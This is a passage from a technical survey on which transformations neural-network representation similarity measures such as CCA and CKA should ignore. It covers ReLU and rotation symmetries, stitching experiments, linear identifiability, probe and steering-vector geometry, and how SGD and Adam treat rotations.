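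In image networks, a residual block adds the output of its layers to its input, which reaches the end of the block through a skip connection. As in the residual stream, reordering and rescaling at the ends of the blocks must be the same for all blocks joined by skip connections. Neurons inside a block can still be reordered and rescaled on their own, because the next layer in the block can undo the change. But Godfrey and colleagues show that stitching two networks together inside a block fails even if they differ only by a symmetry, because the stitching layer transforms the activations inside the block but not the input carried by the skip connection. A poor stitching result there is therefore weak evidence that the two representations differ.

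The table shows which of three measures have enough invariance at each reading point.

| Reading point | Transformations that preserve the function | One-to-one matching distance | Linear CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a GELU | permutations | yes | yes | yes |
| After a ReLU | permutations with per-neuron scaling | no | no | yes |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | orthogonal maps, uniform scaling | no | yes | yes |
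| Residual stream, LayerNorm | orthogonal maps that fix the all-ones vector, uniform scaling | no | yes | yes |
| Queries or keys, no RoPE | all invertible linear maps | no | no | yes |
| Queries or keys, RoPE | rotation and scaling of each coordinate pair | no | no | yes |

### Tests on trained networks

Godfrey and colleagues tested whether later layers can recover from a transformation in the ReLU group but not from a rotation. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to about 87% accuracy, then multiplied the weights and biases of one layer by a random matrix. The matrix was either a permutation with random positive multipliers, which belongs to the ReLU group, or an orthogonal matrix. They froze the network up to that layer, retrained the later layers for 50 epochs and measured the loss of accuracy, which they call the rotation penalty. Over ten trials, the penalty was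 significantly smaller for transformations in the ReLU group.

This fits the theory, because a single change to the next layer's weights exactly undoes a permutation with positive scaling, but no such change undoes a rotation before a ReLU for all inputs. The next layer can always undo a rotation applied after the ReLU, but that rotation may require negative activations, which a ReLU cannot produce. For instance, rotating the running example clockwise by 45 degrees gives neuron 2 an activation of −2.12 for the first input. Since no setting of the weights produces such rotations, an argument for ignoring them must rest on what later layers can decode.

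The minimum group defines which differences between networks a similarity measure must ignore, but not how many of the differences between separately trained networks are of this kind. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by stitching together 32 pairs of convolutional networks, which were trained from different random starting weights and had an average accuracy of 91.3% on CIFAR-10. They connected each pair at one of four ReLU layers, using any linear map of the channels, a low-rank linear map, or a permutation with positive scaling. To train the permutation, they allowed weighted averages of permutations, then rounded the result to a true permutation before testing.

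Unrestricted linear maps nearly preserved the original accuracy. Permutations with scaling lost less than about 10 percentage points at all but one layer. Low-rank maps did significantly worse, even though they have more free parameters. For 512 channels, a rank-one map has 1,023 parameters, while a permutation with scaling has 512, not counting the choice of permutation. So permutation and scaling account for much of the difference between independently trained networks, but not all of it, since unrestricted maps did better.

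Stitching results also fit the idea that the symmetries depend on where the representation is read. Godfrey and colleagues stitched five pairs of vision transformers after each transformer block, where there is no activation function, and maps limited to permutations with scaling gave large losses. In residual networks, losses were generally higher inside blocks than at their ends, even with unrestricted linear maps. At one layer inside a block of a larger residual network, the stitched network did no better than chance, and they could not explain why.

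### A measurement that changes while the function stays fixed

Karasan's study shows how violating the minimum requirement can affect a practical measurement, the number of principal components worth keeping. This number is a property of a single representation, but the same requirement applies. Parallel analysis sets it by shuffling each column of the activation matrix separately, which destroys the correlations between neurons, and keeping the leading components whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data produce.

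Rotating the activations does not change the variance of any principal component, but it does change the variance of individual neurons. In the running example, the largest component has a variance of 2.87 both before and after the 45-degree rotation, while the variances of the two neurons change from 2.67 and 0.67 to 1.00 and 2.33. On average, the covariance matrix of the shuffled data has these neuron variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the same 2.87 is compared with a different benchmark after the rotation.

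To isolate this effect, Karasan took four language models with RMSNorm and between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, and recorded each model's activations on 100 text passages from each of three question-answering datasets. He compared the original activations with a version rotated in a way that preserves the network's function, using identical shuffles for both. The number of components changed for 1,141 of the 1,200 model-passage pairs.

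The main experiment used a fuller procedure that also gives each neuron equal variance and uses the selected components to judge whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. It covered five models, three datasets and five transformations per model. In the median combination, the component count changed for 79% of passages, typically by 2 out of about 39, and the judgement about the evidence changed for 26%. When Karasan repeated the fuller procedure on the four RMSNorm models with a new random shuffle and no rotation, 74 of 1,200 counts changed and none of the judgements did. On ten test prompts, the models chose the same output words before and after the transformations.

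A better way of shuffling would not solve the problem, because Karasan proves that no reference data built from the activations alone can at once keep the distribution of each neuron's activations, rotate along with the original data and remove the correlations. Two alternative scores that depend only on scalar products between activation vectors changed by less than one part in ten million under rotation and distinguished the passages about as well. The evidence comes from small models, and the 1,200-passage control used one rotation per model, but the mechanism is mathematical and doesn't depend on model size.

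### Objections to the argument

Training did not produce Karasan's rotated models or the network with neuron 2 multiplied by ten. A training run produces one setting of the weights, and the geometry of that setting is a fact about the network that people actually use. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* accepts this but adds that the fact is about the weights and the training procedure, not the function. Attributing the geometry to something more general requires showing that it recurs across random seeds and training runs.

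Training can also remove some of the symmetries. Godfrey and colleagues point out that weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, breaks the scaling symmetry. Suppose a neuron's squared incoming weights sum to 9, as do its squared outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by ten and dividing the outgoing weights by ten raises the total from 18 to about 900. Weight decay therefore favours one scale for each neuron, but reordering the neurons doesn't change the penalty. For networks trained this way, the case for ignoring permutations is stronger than the case for ignoring per-neuron scaling, at least for claims about the trained networks rather than the functions they compute.

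Activations can also be more useful than a quantity that depends only on the function. Armenta tested whether one such quantity could detect adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. The quantity is a matrix of how much each input pixel contributes to each class score, and it is the same for all networks that compute the same function near a given input. Activations from the network's second-to-last layer did better with five of the six detectors. This doesn't refute the argument, since each detector works on a single network and never compares two weight settings.

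Taken literally, the premise that the same function means the same model would require a similarity measure to ignore too many changes. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output, so its incoming weights, and therefore its activations, can be anything. If a layer of ten uncorrelated neurons includes one such neuron, replacing its activations with an unrelated pattern lowers the CCA score from 1 to about 0.9, although no output changes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* avoids this case by counting only changes that preserve the function at every weight setting, which is reasonable but does not follow from the premise.

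An exact symmetry must preserve the network's output for every possible input, but researchers observe a network on finitely many inputs, where many more changes leave its outputs the same. Suppose the weighted sums before the ReLU in the running example equal the activations. If we rotate them anticlockwise by 45 degrees, they become (2.12, 3.54), (0, 2.83) and (0, 0). None of these values are negative, so the ReLU doesn't change them, and the next layer can undo the rotation to give 5, 4 and 0 as before. But on a fourth input with weighted sums of −1 and 3, the original network outputs 3 and the rotated one outputs 2. If "the same model" means the same behaviour on typical data, the minimum group may therefore be larger than the exact one.

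Requiring exact equality also makes the group change abruptly where behaviour changes gradually. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. Its group is the same as a ReLU's for every slope between 0 and 1, then expands to all invertible linear maps at 1, where the function becomes linear. Godfrey and colleagues trained residual networks with slopes from 0.0001 to 1 and stitched them using permutations with scaling. The pattern of losses across layers was already starting to change at a slope of 0.9, but they found the results hard to interpret because accuracy fell from about 89% at small slopes to 73% at 0.9 and 42% at 1.

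The argument sets a minimum group of transformations that a similarity measure should ignore, but no maximum. It rules out, for example, the claim that the individual coordinates of a residual stream under RMSNorm are special because of what the network computes. Consistent with this, Godfrey and colleagues found that neurons in layers without an activation function are no easier to interpret than rotated combinations of them. After a GELU, the minimum contains only permutations, so the argument allows both a measure that ignores only permutations and CCA, which ignores every invertible linear map. The stitching results show that independently trained networks differ by more than their exact symmetries. The symmetries alone don't settle whether a measure should count those further differences, because that depends on what later layers do with the activations and on how training shapes them.

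## Invertible linear maps: the case for ignoring them and where it fails

After a ReLU, the symmetries that preserve a network's function only reorder and rescale neurons, but CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map. This broader invariance can be defended by considering what the next layer could do with the activations, or how much we can infer about them from the network's outputs.

### What the next layer can undo

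Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced CCA as a tool for comparing deep networks. They treat a neuron as the list of its responses to n inputs, and a layer as the subspace that these lists span, so mixing the neurons with an invertible matrix leaves the layer unchanged. They valued this invariance because it let them compare networks of different architectures, whose neurons have no natural pairing.

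Kornblith and colleagues, who credit Raghu and colleagues with the idea, spell out the supporting argument. Suppose the next layer computes σ(XW + β), where W contains its weights and β its biases. If we replace X with XA and W with $A^{-1}W$, then

$$(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW,$$

so the next layer's output stays the same for any activation function σ. In the running example, let A keep neuron 1 and replace neuron 2 with the sum of both neurons. The activations (4,1), (2,2) and (0,0) become (4,5), (2,4) and (0,0). The next layer used to add the two neurons. Now it can read neuron 2 alone and still get 5, 4 and 0.

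Raghu and colleagues also had evidence that useful information is spread over many neurons. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they projected a layer of 512 neurons onto the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest, and accuracy stayed nearly the same. When they kept individual neurons instead, chosen at random or by how active they were, they needed far more than 25 to reach that accuracy. This supports ignoring the neuron axes, but it is weak support for ignoring stretching, because SVCCA discards low-variance directions before it ranks the rest.

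The algebra holds only when A acts directly before a linear layer. As discussed for the ReLU group, this is restrictive, because most maps before a ReLU cannot be undone and most maps after it give activations that a ReLU cannot produce. Inserting an extra linear layer would avoid this but change the architecture. Convolutional layers are also limited, because they can undo a mixing of channels but not an arbitrary mixing of positions. When Raghu and colleagues compare different convolutional layers, they flatten each one, so CCA also ignores mixtures that no convolution could undo.

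The next layer's weights must also change. If the next layer in the example keeps adding both neurons, it outputs 9, 6 and 0. Two trained networks each have their own fixed weights, so the argument shows only that some next layer could extract the same things from either representation, not that the two networks do so.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, concludes from the same algebra that representations are defined only up to invertible linear maps. This is right for the layers in Cain's experiments, which feed directly into a linear classifier, but it does not hold for hidden layers in general.

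### Identical outputs and the linear identifiability theorem

Suppose two models assign the same probabilities to every possible output for every input. How different can their representations be? Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, answer this for models of the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))}.$$

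Here f(x) is the representation of the input x, a column of M numbers, and g(y) is a vector of the same length for each label y. In a classifier, f(x) is the activations of the last layer before the output, and g(y) contains the output weights for class y. In a language model such as GPT-2, the labels are the possible next tokens.

The theorem covers two such models that have the same M and give the same probabilities for every input. It also requires a condition called diversity, which means that there are M pairs of labels for which the differences g(a) − g(b) are linearly independent in each model. Then a single invertible matrix A satisfies f′(x) = A f(x) for every input x.

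The proof is short. Dividing the probability of label a by that of label b cancels the denominator. Since the ratio is the same in both models, taking logarithms gives

$$(g(a)-g(b))^\top f(x) = (g'(a)-g'(b))^\top f'(x).$$

Writing this equation for all M pairs, with the differences as the columns of L and L′, gives $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$. Diversity makes both matrices invertible, so $f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top f(x)$, and the matrix multiplying f(x) does not depend on x.

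Conversely, by the absorption argument, the output vectors g can compensate for any invertible linear map of f. So if f and g can be arbitrary functions, the invertible linear maps are exactly the right group for a claim about the outputs at this reading point. But the architecture can narrow this group. If the last step before the output is an RMSNorm without a learned gain, all activation vectors have the same length, and for sufficiently varied inputs only an orthogonal map can take one such set of vectors to another.

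Diversity requires at least M + 1 labels for a representation of M neurons. GPT-2 easily has enough labels, with about 50,000 tokens and roughly a thousand neurons in its representation. A CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten classes, so the theorem covers at most nine neurons. In a last layer of 512 neurons, activations can change along at least 503 directions without affecting any output, and those changes need not be linear. The theorem also gives no guarantee for earlier layers.

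Roeder and colleagues tested the prediction on trained networks. In a simulation with 18 classes and a two-dimensional representation, the mean CCA correlation between two networks approached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. For networks that learned to match image patches, linear similarity rose with more training, more data and more hidden units. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers were more linearly related than three earlier ones. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't strictly test it, because the four models differ in width and output probabilities.

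*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes a later "all-or-none" theorem. Under certain conditions, a linear property of the representation holds in either all models with the same output distribution or none of them.

### Nearly identical outputs

Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that nearly equal outputs do not imply representations that are nearly linear maps of each other. The paper measures the gap between outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are equal. If there are at least M + 1 labels, two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have representations that are far from any linear relation.

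A small version of the construction has four labels and a two-neuron representation. In model 1, the output vectors for cat, dog, ship and truck point right, up, left and down, and all have length ρ. Each label has one input, whose activation vector has length 1 and points the same way as the output vector. Model 2 is the same except that dog and ship swap both their output vectors and their activation vectors. The activation vector for cat is therefore opposite the one for ship in model 1 and opposite the one for dog in model 2. Linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite, so no linear map turns one representation into the other. The CCA score between the two representations is 0.5.

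Increasing ρ changes only the output vectors, so the score remains 0.5. The KL divergence falls from 0.12 at ρ = 1 to 0.033 at ρ = 5 and 0.00045 at ρ = 10. At ρ = 10, both models assign the right label a probability above 0.9999.

The KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so disagreements about unlikely labels barely affect it. At ρ = 10, model 1 gives "dog" about 22,000 times the probability of "ship" for the cat input, and model 2 does the reverse. The identifiability proof builds its linear map from these ratios. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance, based on how much the logarithms of such ratios vary, and prove that a small value does limit how far two representations can be from a linear relation.

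The problem also occurs in trained networks. Some classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 performed similarly well but had substantially different representations, apparently through the same mechanism. In synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer to each other under the new distance and had more similar representations. So identifiability can justify ignoring linear maps at the last layer, but it gives no reason to expect a high CCA score whenever two models behave alike.

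### More neurons than inputs

The best-known objection to this group is Theorem 1 of Kornblith and colleagues. Let X and Y be activation matrices with n rows and p columns, both of rank n, which requires at least as many neurons as inputs. If a measure s is invariant to invertible linear maps of its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z, so all rank-n representations get the same score against a given Z.

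To prove it, add p − n linearly independent rows to X, all orthogonal to the existing rows, to get an invertible p-by-p matrix X′. Construct Y′ from Y in the same way, and let $A = X'^{-1}Y'$. Then A is invertible and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation give XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Most measures centre the activations first, which makes each column sum to zero, so the matrix has rank at most n − 1. The proof still works if we write the centred columns in a basis of the (n − 1)-dimensional space of vectors whose entries sum to zero. The threshold drops by one, to n − 1 neurons.

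The three-input example sits exactly at this threshold, with two neurons and n − 1 = 2. Its centred activations are (2,0), (0,1) and (−2,−1). Take a second network with the arbitrary centred activations (3,1), (−5,1) and (2,−2). We need a matrix A that maps one to the other. Input 1 requires its first row to be (1.5, 0.5), and input 2 requires its second row to be (−5, 1). Input 3 then comes out right automatically, because the rows of both matrices sum to zero:

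$$-2\,(1.5,\ 0.5) - (-5,\ 1) = (2,\ -2).$$

The determinant of A is 4, so A is invertible and CCA gives 1. Inputs 1 and 2 are the closest pair in the original and the farthest in the second network, while inputs 1 and 3 go from farthest to closest. Linear CKA is 0.29.

The CCA formula gives the same result for any such pair. Two centred neurons whose activations don't lie on one line span the plane of three-number lists that sum to zero. $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are therefore orthonormal bases of the same plane, so $\lVert Q_Y^\top Q_X \rVert_F^2$ is 2, and dividing by the width of 2 gives 1.

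The score is also inflated well before the threshold. If the spans of two layers are randomly oriented relative to each other, the expected CCA score is the width of the wider layer divided by n − 1. For layers of 512 neurons, that is 0.51 with 1,000 inputs and 0.05 with 10,000.

### Three repairs and what they cost

Using more inputs than neurons fixes this problem, but that is easier for a narrow layer than for a convolutional one. A layer with 96 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 98,304 neurons when flattened, while the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural for a similarity measure to need more examples than the network was trained on.

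Raghu and colleagues avoid the problem when they compare the same layer in two networks by counting each position in each image as a separate data point, which gives 96 neurons and 51 million data points. This also reduces the group to maps of the channels, the ones that a following convolution can undo. But the method needs positions that correspond in the two layers. Neighbouring positions also depend on overlapping parts of the image, so they add less information than the same number of independent data points would.

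Regularisation, which penalises large weights in the alignment, removes the invariance to invertible linear maps that it was meant to preserve. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable normalisation, increasing the penalty in regularised CCA moves the score continuously from CCA to linear CKA. At any penalty above zero, stretching a direction changes the score, and they object that the penalty makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous.

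Theorem 1 applies to any invariant score, including one computed by fitting the linear map on some inputs and testing it on others. A map that merely memorised its training inputs should do badly on the held-out inputs, but if there are at least as many neurons as training and test inputs combined, an invariant held-out score is still the same for every full-rank representation.

Held-out scores do differ in practice because, with too few inputs, many maps fit the training data perfectly, and the usual choice among them, the one with the smallest weights, isn't invariant. Suppose the only training input has activations (1,1) and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit are (1,1), and they predict 1 for a test input with activations (1,0). If we multiply neuron 2 by ten, the training input becomes (1,10), the smallest weights are about (0.02, 0.2), and the prediction for the same test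 input is 0.02. With more training inputs than neurons, ordinary least squares has one solution and the invariance returns. So the held-out fit is an invariant measure only when there are already enough inputs for the first repair.

### Angles, norms and neighbours

A similarity measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps cannot reflect angles, norms or distances in a representation, even with unlimited inputs. An invertible linear map can turn a right angle into a one-degree angle, and it can change how strongly a network represents one thing relative to another. If two layers of 20 neurons share ten directions and their other directions are unrelated, CCA gives 0.5 whether the shared directions carry 99% of the variance or 1%.

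Cain measured the effect by inserting invertible maps before the final classifier and adjusting the classifier's weights to compensate. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average, and each input kept about eight of its ten nearest neighbours. In a convolutional network with 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the cosine changed by 0.05 on average, and a similar share of neighbours changed. These amounts depend on how strongly the chosen maps stretch the space, so they illustrate the effect but don't estimate how much separately trained networks differ.

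Some of the information lost by ignoring invertible linear maps is reproducible across training runs. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten translation transformers from different random starting weights. In the activations just after a step that rescales each channel, linear CKA showed a checkerboard pattern, in which attention layers resembled other attention layers more than they resembled feed-forward layers. CCA could not show this, because rescaling channels is an invertible linear map and so leaves CCA scores unchanged. Such rescaling also affects gradient descent, which is another reason to doubt that it is only a change of notation.

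### Probe weights and steering vectors

A probe and a steering vector respond differently to an invertible map, as the tenfold scaling of neuron 2 showed, although researchers often treat them as one "direction" of a concept. Let h be a column vector of activations, which the map turns into Ah. A steering vector v is added to h, and since A(h + v) − Ah = Av, it becomes Av. A probe w gives the reading $w^\top h$. To give the same reading after the map, it has to become $A^{-\top}w$, because $(A^{-\top}w)^\top Ah = w^\top h$.

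The two rules coincide only when A is orthogonal. Under a uniform scaling by s, the steering vector is multiplied by s and the probe is divided by s, so their directions agree but their lengths don't. Under any other stretch, the two rules also differ in direction. Adding v changes the probe's reading by $w^\top v$, which stays the same under every invertible map. In the example with the tenfold scaling, it was 2 both before and after.

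*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* proves that no formula can consistently convert a probe into a steering vector, except one that always returns zero. Two neurons are enough to show why. Take a probe that reads neuron 1 and ignores neuron 2. Replacing neuron 2 with b times neuron 1 plus c times neuron 2 leaves this probe unchanged, for any b and any non-zero c. A consistent formula would therefore have to return a steering vector $(u_1, u_2)$ that this map also leaves unchanged. The map turns it into $(u_1,\ bu_1 + cu_2)$, which equals $(u_1, u_2)$ for every b and every non-zero c only if $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both zero.

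Multiplying a probe's weight vector w by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations converts it into a vector that transforms as a steering vector does, because Σ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. The result depends on the inputs as well as on the probe.

This affects published comparisons. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* cites work by Bhalla and colleagues, who added both steering vectors and probe weights to activations and compared the two by cosine similarity. Li and colleagues were more careful when they steered a language model towards truthful answers, normalising the steering direction and scaling it by the standard deviation of the activations along it. With a probe direction, the resulting vector is consistent under rotations and uniform scaling, but not under maps that stretch some directions more than others.

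### The causal inner product

Language models have the same split at their output. The last activation vector, λ(x), transforms like a displacement, and the output vector of each token, γ(y), transforms like a probe. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed in 2024 to restore a geometry by choosing one particular coordinate system. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the construction as

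$$g(y) = A(\gamma(y) - \bar\gamma_0), \qquad \ell(x) = A^{-\top}\lambda(x).$$

The product $\ell(x)^\top g(y)$ equals $\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)$ minus a term that is the same for every token, so the output probabilities don't change. In practice, A whitens the output vectors. The ordinary scalar product in the new coordinates is the causal inner product. In the original coordinates, the causal inner product of two differences $d_1$ and $d_2$ between output vectors is $d_1^\top C^{-1} d_2$, where C is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary.

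Invertible linear maps leave the causal cosine unchanged, but they can change the ordinary cosine. Suppose the output vectors have variances of 1 and 100 in two uncorrelated coordinates, and two concepts have the directions (1,1) and (1,−1). Their ordinary cosine is 0, and their causal cosine is 0.98. If we divide the second coordinate of the output vectors by 10 and multiply the same coordinate of the activations by 10, every output stays the same, but the directions become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their ordinary cosine rises to 0.98, while their causal cosine is still 0.98.

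Many other inner products are equally stable. For example, whitening the activations instead of the output vectors, as Cain suggests, gives an inner product that generally assigns different angles. Park and colleagues prefer theirs because they think concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender it refers to, should be orthogonal. Probing and steering directions for the same concept then line up in a single space. A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word names an animal.

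In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) challenge the evidence in both papers. They argue that the reported orthogonality and the polytopes the follow-up found for categories arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces, appearing "practically everywhere, even at places they should not".

The arithmetic supports them on orthogonality. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016. Whitening reduces the typical cosine between token vectors to about that level however the model arranged them, much as it turned the three inputs of the running example into an equilateral triangle. Near-orthogonality between two unrelated concepts after whitening is therefore weak evidence that the geometry reflects meaning. Stronger evidence would be related concepts that are clearly not orthogonal, or a difference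 between real concepts and random groups of tokens.

Despite this criticism, the causal inner product is still determined by the model and unaffected by any change of coordinates, so a researcher can ignore all invertible linear maps and still report an angle. But the orthogonality results don't establish that this is the right inner product for measuring that angle.

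## Rotations and uniform scaling: the case from training and its limits

The next layer's weights can compensate for an invertible linear map of its input, but the map still changes how that layer learns. Kornblith and colleagues therefore argue for invariance only to orthogonal maps and uniform scaling. Their choice is now close to a default. For example, *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) requires its two new measures to be invariant to rotation, uniform scaling and shifts, but not to arbitrary linear maps, and cites Kornblith and colleagues as the reason.

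### Gradient descent on rotated activations

Suppose a layer with weights W reads the activations X and computes Z = XW. Let G contain the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of Z. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by $-\eta X^\top G$, so it changes the layer's outputs by

$$\Delta Z = -\eta\, XX^\top G.$$

This formula depends on the activations only through $XX^\top$, the matrix of dot products between the inputs' activation vectors. A rotation $Q$ leaves this matrix unchanged, because $XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, whereas a general invertible map $A$ turns it into $XAA^\top X^\top$.

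In the running example, the activations are (4,1), (2,2) and (0,0). Suppose the loss has a derivative of −1 for input 1 and 0 for the other two. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step raises the three outputs by 0.17, 0.10 and 0. Rotating the activations doesn't change these increases. If we multiply neuron 2's activations by ten, the step raises the outputs by 1.16, 2.08 and 0, so training on input 1 now changes the output for input 2 more than the output for input 1.

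A rotation also changes the outputs before training starts, from XW to XQW. The argument therefore requires starting weights with a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent normal draws, so that W and QW are equally likely. Each run on the rotated activations that starts from W then matches an equally likely run on the original activations that starts from QW. The two runs give the same outputs at every step and send the same gradients back to the earlier layers, so the match holds even if the rest of the network is nonlinear.

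*Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) proves a related theorem about networks whose first layer is fully connected and starts from rotationally symmetric weights. What such a network learns by gradient descent depends on the training inputs only through the table of their scalar products, whatever the loss and the architecture after the first layer. Whitening is an invertible linear map when the inputs vary in every direction, and it can remove the information in this table. If there are at least as many features as inputs, and the whitening uses the training and test inputs together, all the inputs become orthogonal to one another. The trained network's predictions on test inputs then carry no information about the correct answers. In the same situation, CCA gives every pair of full-rank representations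 the same score, because it ignores exactly what whitening removes.

This case against linear maps weakens when data are plentiful. With more inputs than features, a linear model has a single best solution, and whitening changes the order of learning but not that solution's predictions. In the centred example, the two principal directions have sums of squares of 8.6 and 1.4, so when gradient descent has learned 82% of what it will learn along the first, it has learned 24% along the second. Whitening makes the two speeds equal. Wadia and colleagues expect whitening to have a minimal effect on generalisation when inputs greatly outnumber features.

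### What equal distributions establish

The result is about distributions over training runs. Two fair dice have the same distribution, but two throws usually differ. Similarly, the result doesn't make two trained networks interchangeable because, as with the linear maps of the previous section, each network has its own fixed weights.

The argument does support ignoring rotations when the claim is about what a new layer, trained from scratch by gradient descent, would learn from a representation. This includes transfer learning, where researchers reuse one network's early layers and train new layers on top.

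Elementwise nonlinearities limit the argument further. The proof applies the rotation between the activations and the next layer's weights, with no nonlinearity in between. Before a ReLU, rotated copies of the weights are equally likely at the start of training, but may no longer be after the first gradient step. For example, suppose an input gives two neurons weighted sums of −1 and 3. The ReLU outputs 0 for neuron 1, which therefore gets no gradient from this input, so only neuron 2's weights change. If we rotate the sums clockwise by 45 degrees, they become 1.41 and 2.83, and both neurons' weights change.

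The training argument also conflicts with the argument from a network's function. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant preserves the function, but it changes the effect of a gradient descent step. Suppose a neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, and receives an input of 1. If the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is −1 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step changes both weights to 1.1 and raises the output from 1 to 1.21. If the incoming weight is instead 10 and the outgoing weight 0.1, the function is the same, but the step changes the weights to 10.01 and 1.1 and raises the output to about 11.0. This gives an analyst who cares about learning a reason to count the rescaling as a difference, even though one who cares about the function must ignore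 it.

### Adam depends on the axes

Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so the update depends on the choice of axes. On the first step, Adam moves every weight by nearly the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. Suppose gradient descent would move the next layer's two weights in the direction (4, 1). It would move them in that direction however we rotate the axes, but Adam moves them along (1, 1). If we rotate the activations anticlockwise by 45 degrees, the direction (4, 1) becomes (2.12, 3.54), Adam again moves along (1, 1), and rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0), so the two runs differ after one step.

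*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that stochastic gradient descent is equivariant to all rotations of the weights, while Adam is equivariant to permutations but not to rotations in general. Adam is also equivariant to flipping a weight's sign, because it squares the gradients.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested the consequences by training pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The models in each pair differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys in each attention head, so they started as the same function, and they saw the same data in the same order. As a baseline, Singh also trained pairs whose weights differed by about one part in ten million. Under SGD, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the baseline pairs. Under Adam, they separated at the first step, with outputs that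 differed 10,000 times more than the baseline's. By the end of training, the matrices that determine the attention scores were 56% apart. The rotated pairs stayed together under a version of Adam that uses one shared step size for all weights. They also stayed together under Muon, a newer optimiser, apart from numerical drift that its baseline pairs showed too.

Rotations did not fully account for these differences. On a text task, Singh rotated one trained network to fit its partner as well as possible and then averaged their weights. The averaged network's loss was 0.052 nats higher than the two networks' mean loss, whereas averaging did not raise the loss for pairs trained with the rotation-respecting optimisers.

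Singh's test compares matched runs, which is stricter than comparing distributions. But the training argument uses matched runs to derive equal distributions, so the derivation fails under Adam.

How much a rotation affects training with Adam depends on which weights it mixes. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, rotated the gradients before passing them to Adam and rotated its steps back. Random rotations of all the weights together slowed training by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% for a small vision transformer, but had little effect on a ResNet-50. Rotations that mixed only the weights entering the same neuron caused no significant slowdown in any of the three. Rotating a layer's input activations also mixes only the weights entering the same neuron. Kornblith and colleagues' claim may therefore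 hold under Adam for the speed of learning, even though it fails for the particular solution reached.

Researchers disagree about whether the dependence on axes is useful. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) argues that if two transformers compute the same function in rotated coordinates, any difference in how they train is arbitrary, and that removing it might improve performance. The slowdowns that Maes and colleagues measured suggest instead that Adam benefits from the ordinary axes.

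### A three-way conflict

After a ReLU, the argument from function requires a measure to be invariant to per-neuron rescaling, and the argument from training supports invariance to rotations. A measure with both invariances is invariant to every invertible linear map, because the singular value decomposition splits any such map into a rotation, a stretch of each axis and another rotation. For example, replacing neuron 2 with the sum of neurons 1 and 2 is equivalent to a rotation, then a stretch of the two axes by 1.62 and 0.62, then another rotation.

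If a rotation-invariant measure is also invariant to rescaling one neuron, it is invariant to rescaling any neuron, because rotations include swaps of two neurons. Invariance to rescalings of up to 1% likewise implies invariance to rescaling by any positive factor, because small rescalings can be repeated.

Theorem 1 of Kornblith and colleagues then implies that no measure computed from activations alone can be invariant to both ReLU rescaling and rotations and still distinguish full-rank representations when neurons outnumber inputs. Existing measures each lack one of these properties. CCA cannot distinguish such representations, linear CKA is not invariant to ReLU rescaling, and the G-ReLU-Procrustes measure of Godfrey and colleagues is not invariant to rotations. In the previous section's three-input example with an arbitrary second network, CCA gave 1 and linear CKA gave 0.29. Optimally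 pairing the neurons after removing scale gives an average correlation of 0.49.

A measure that is not invariant to rotations is the natural choice for a claim about single neurons. However, it will treat two networks as different if they use the same information but spread it differently over their neurons.

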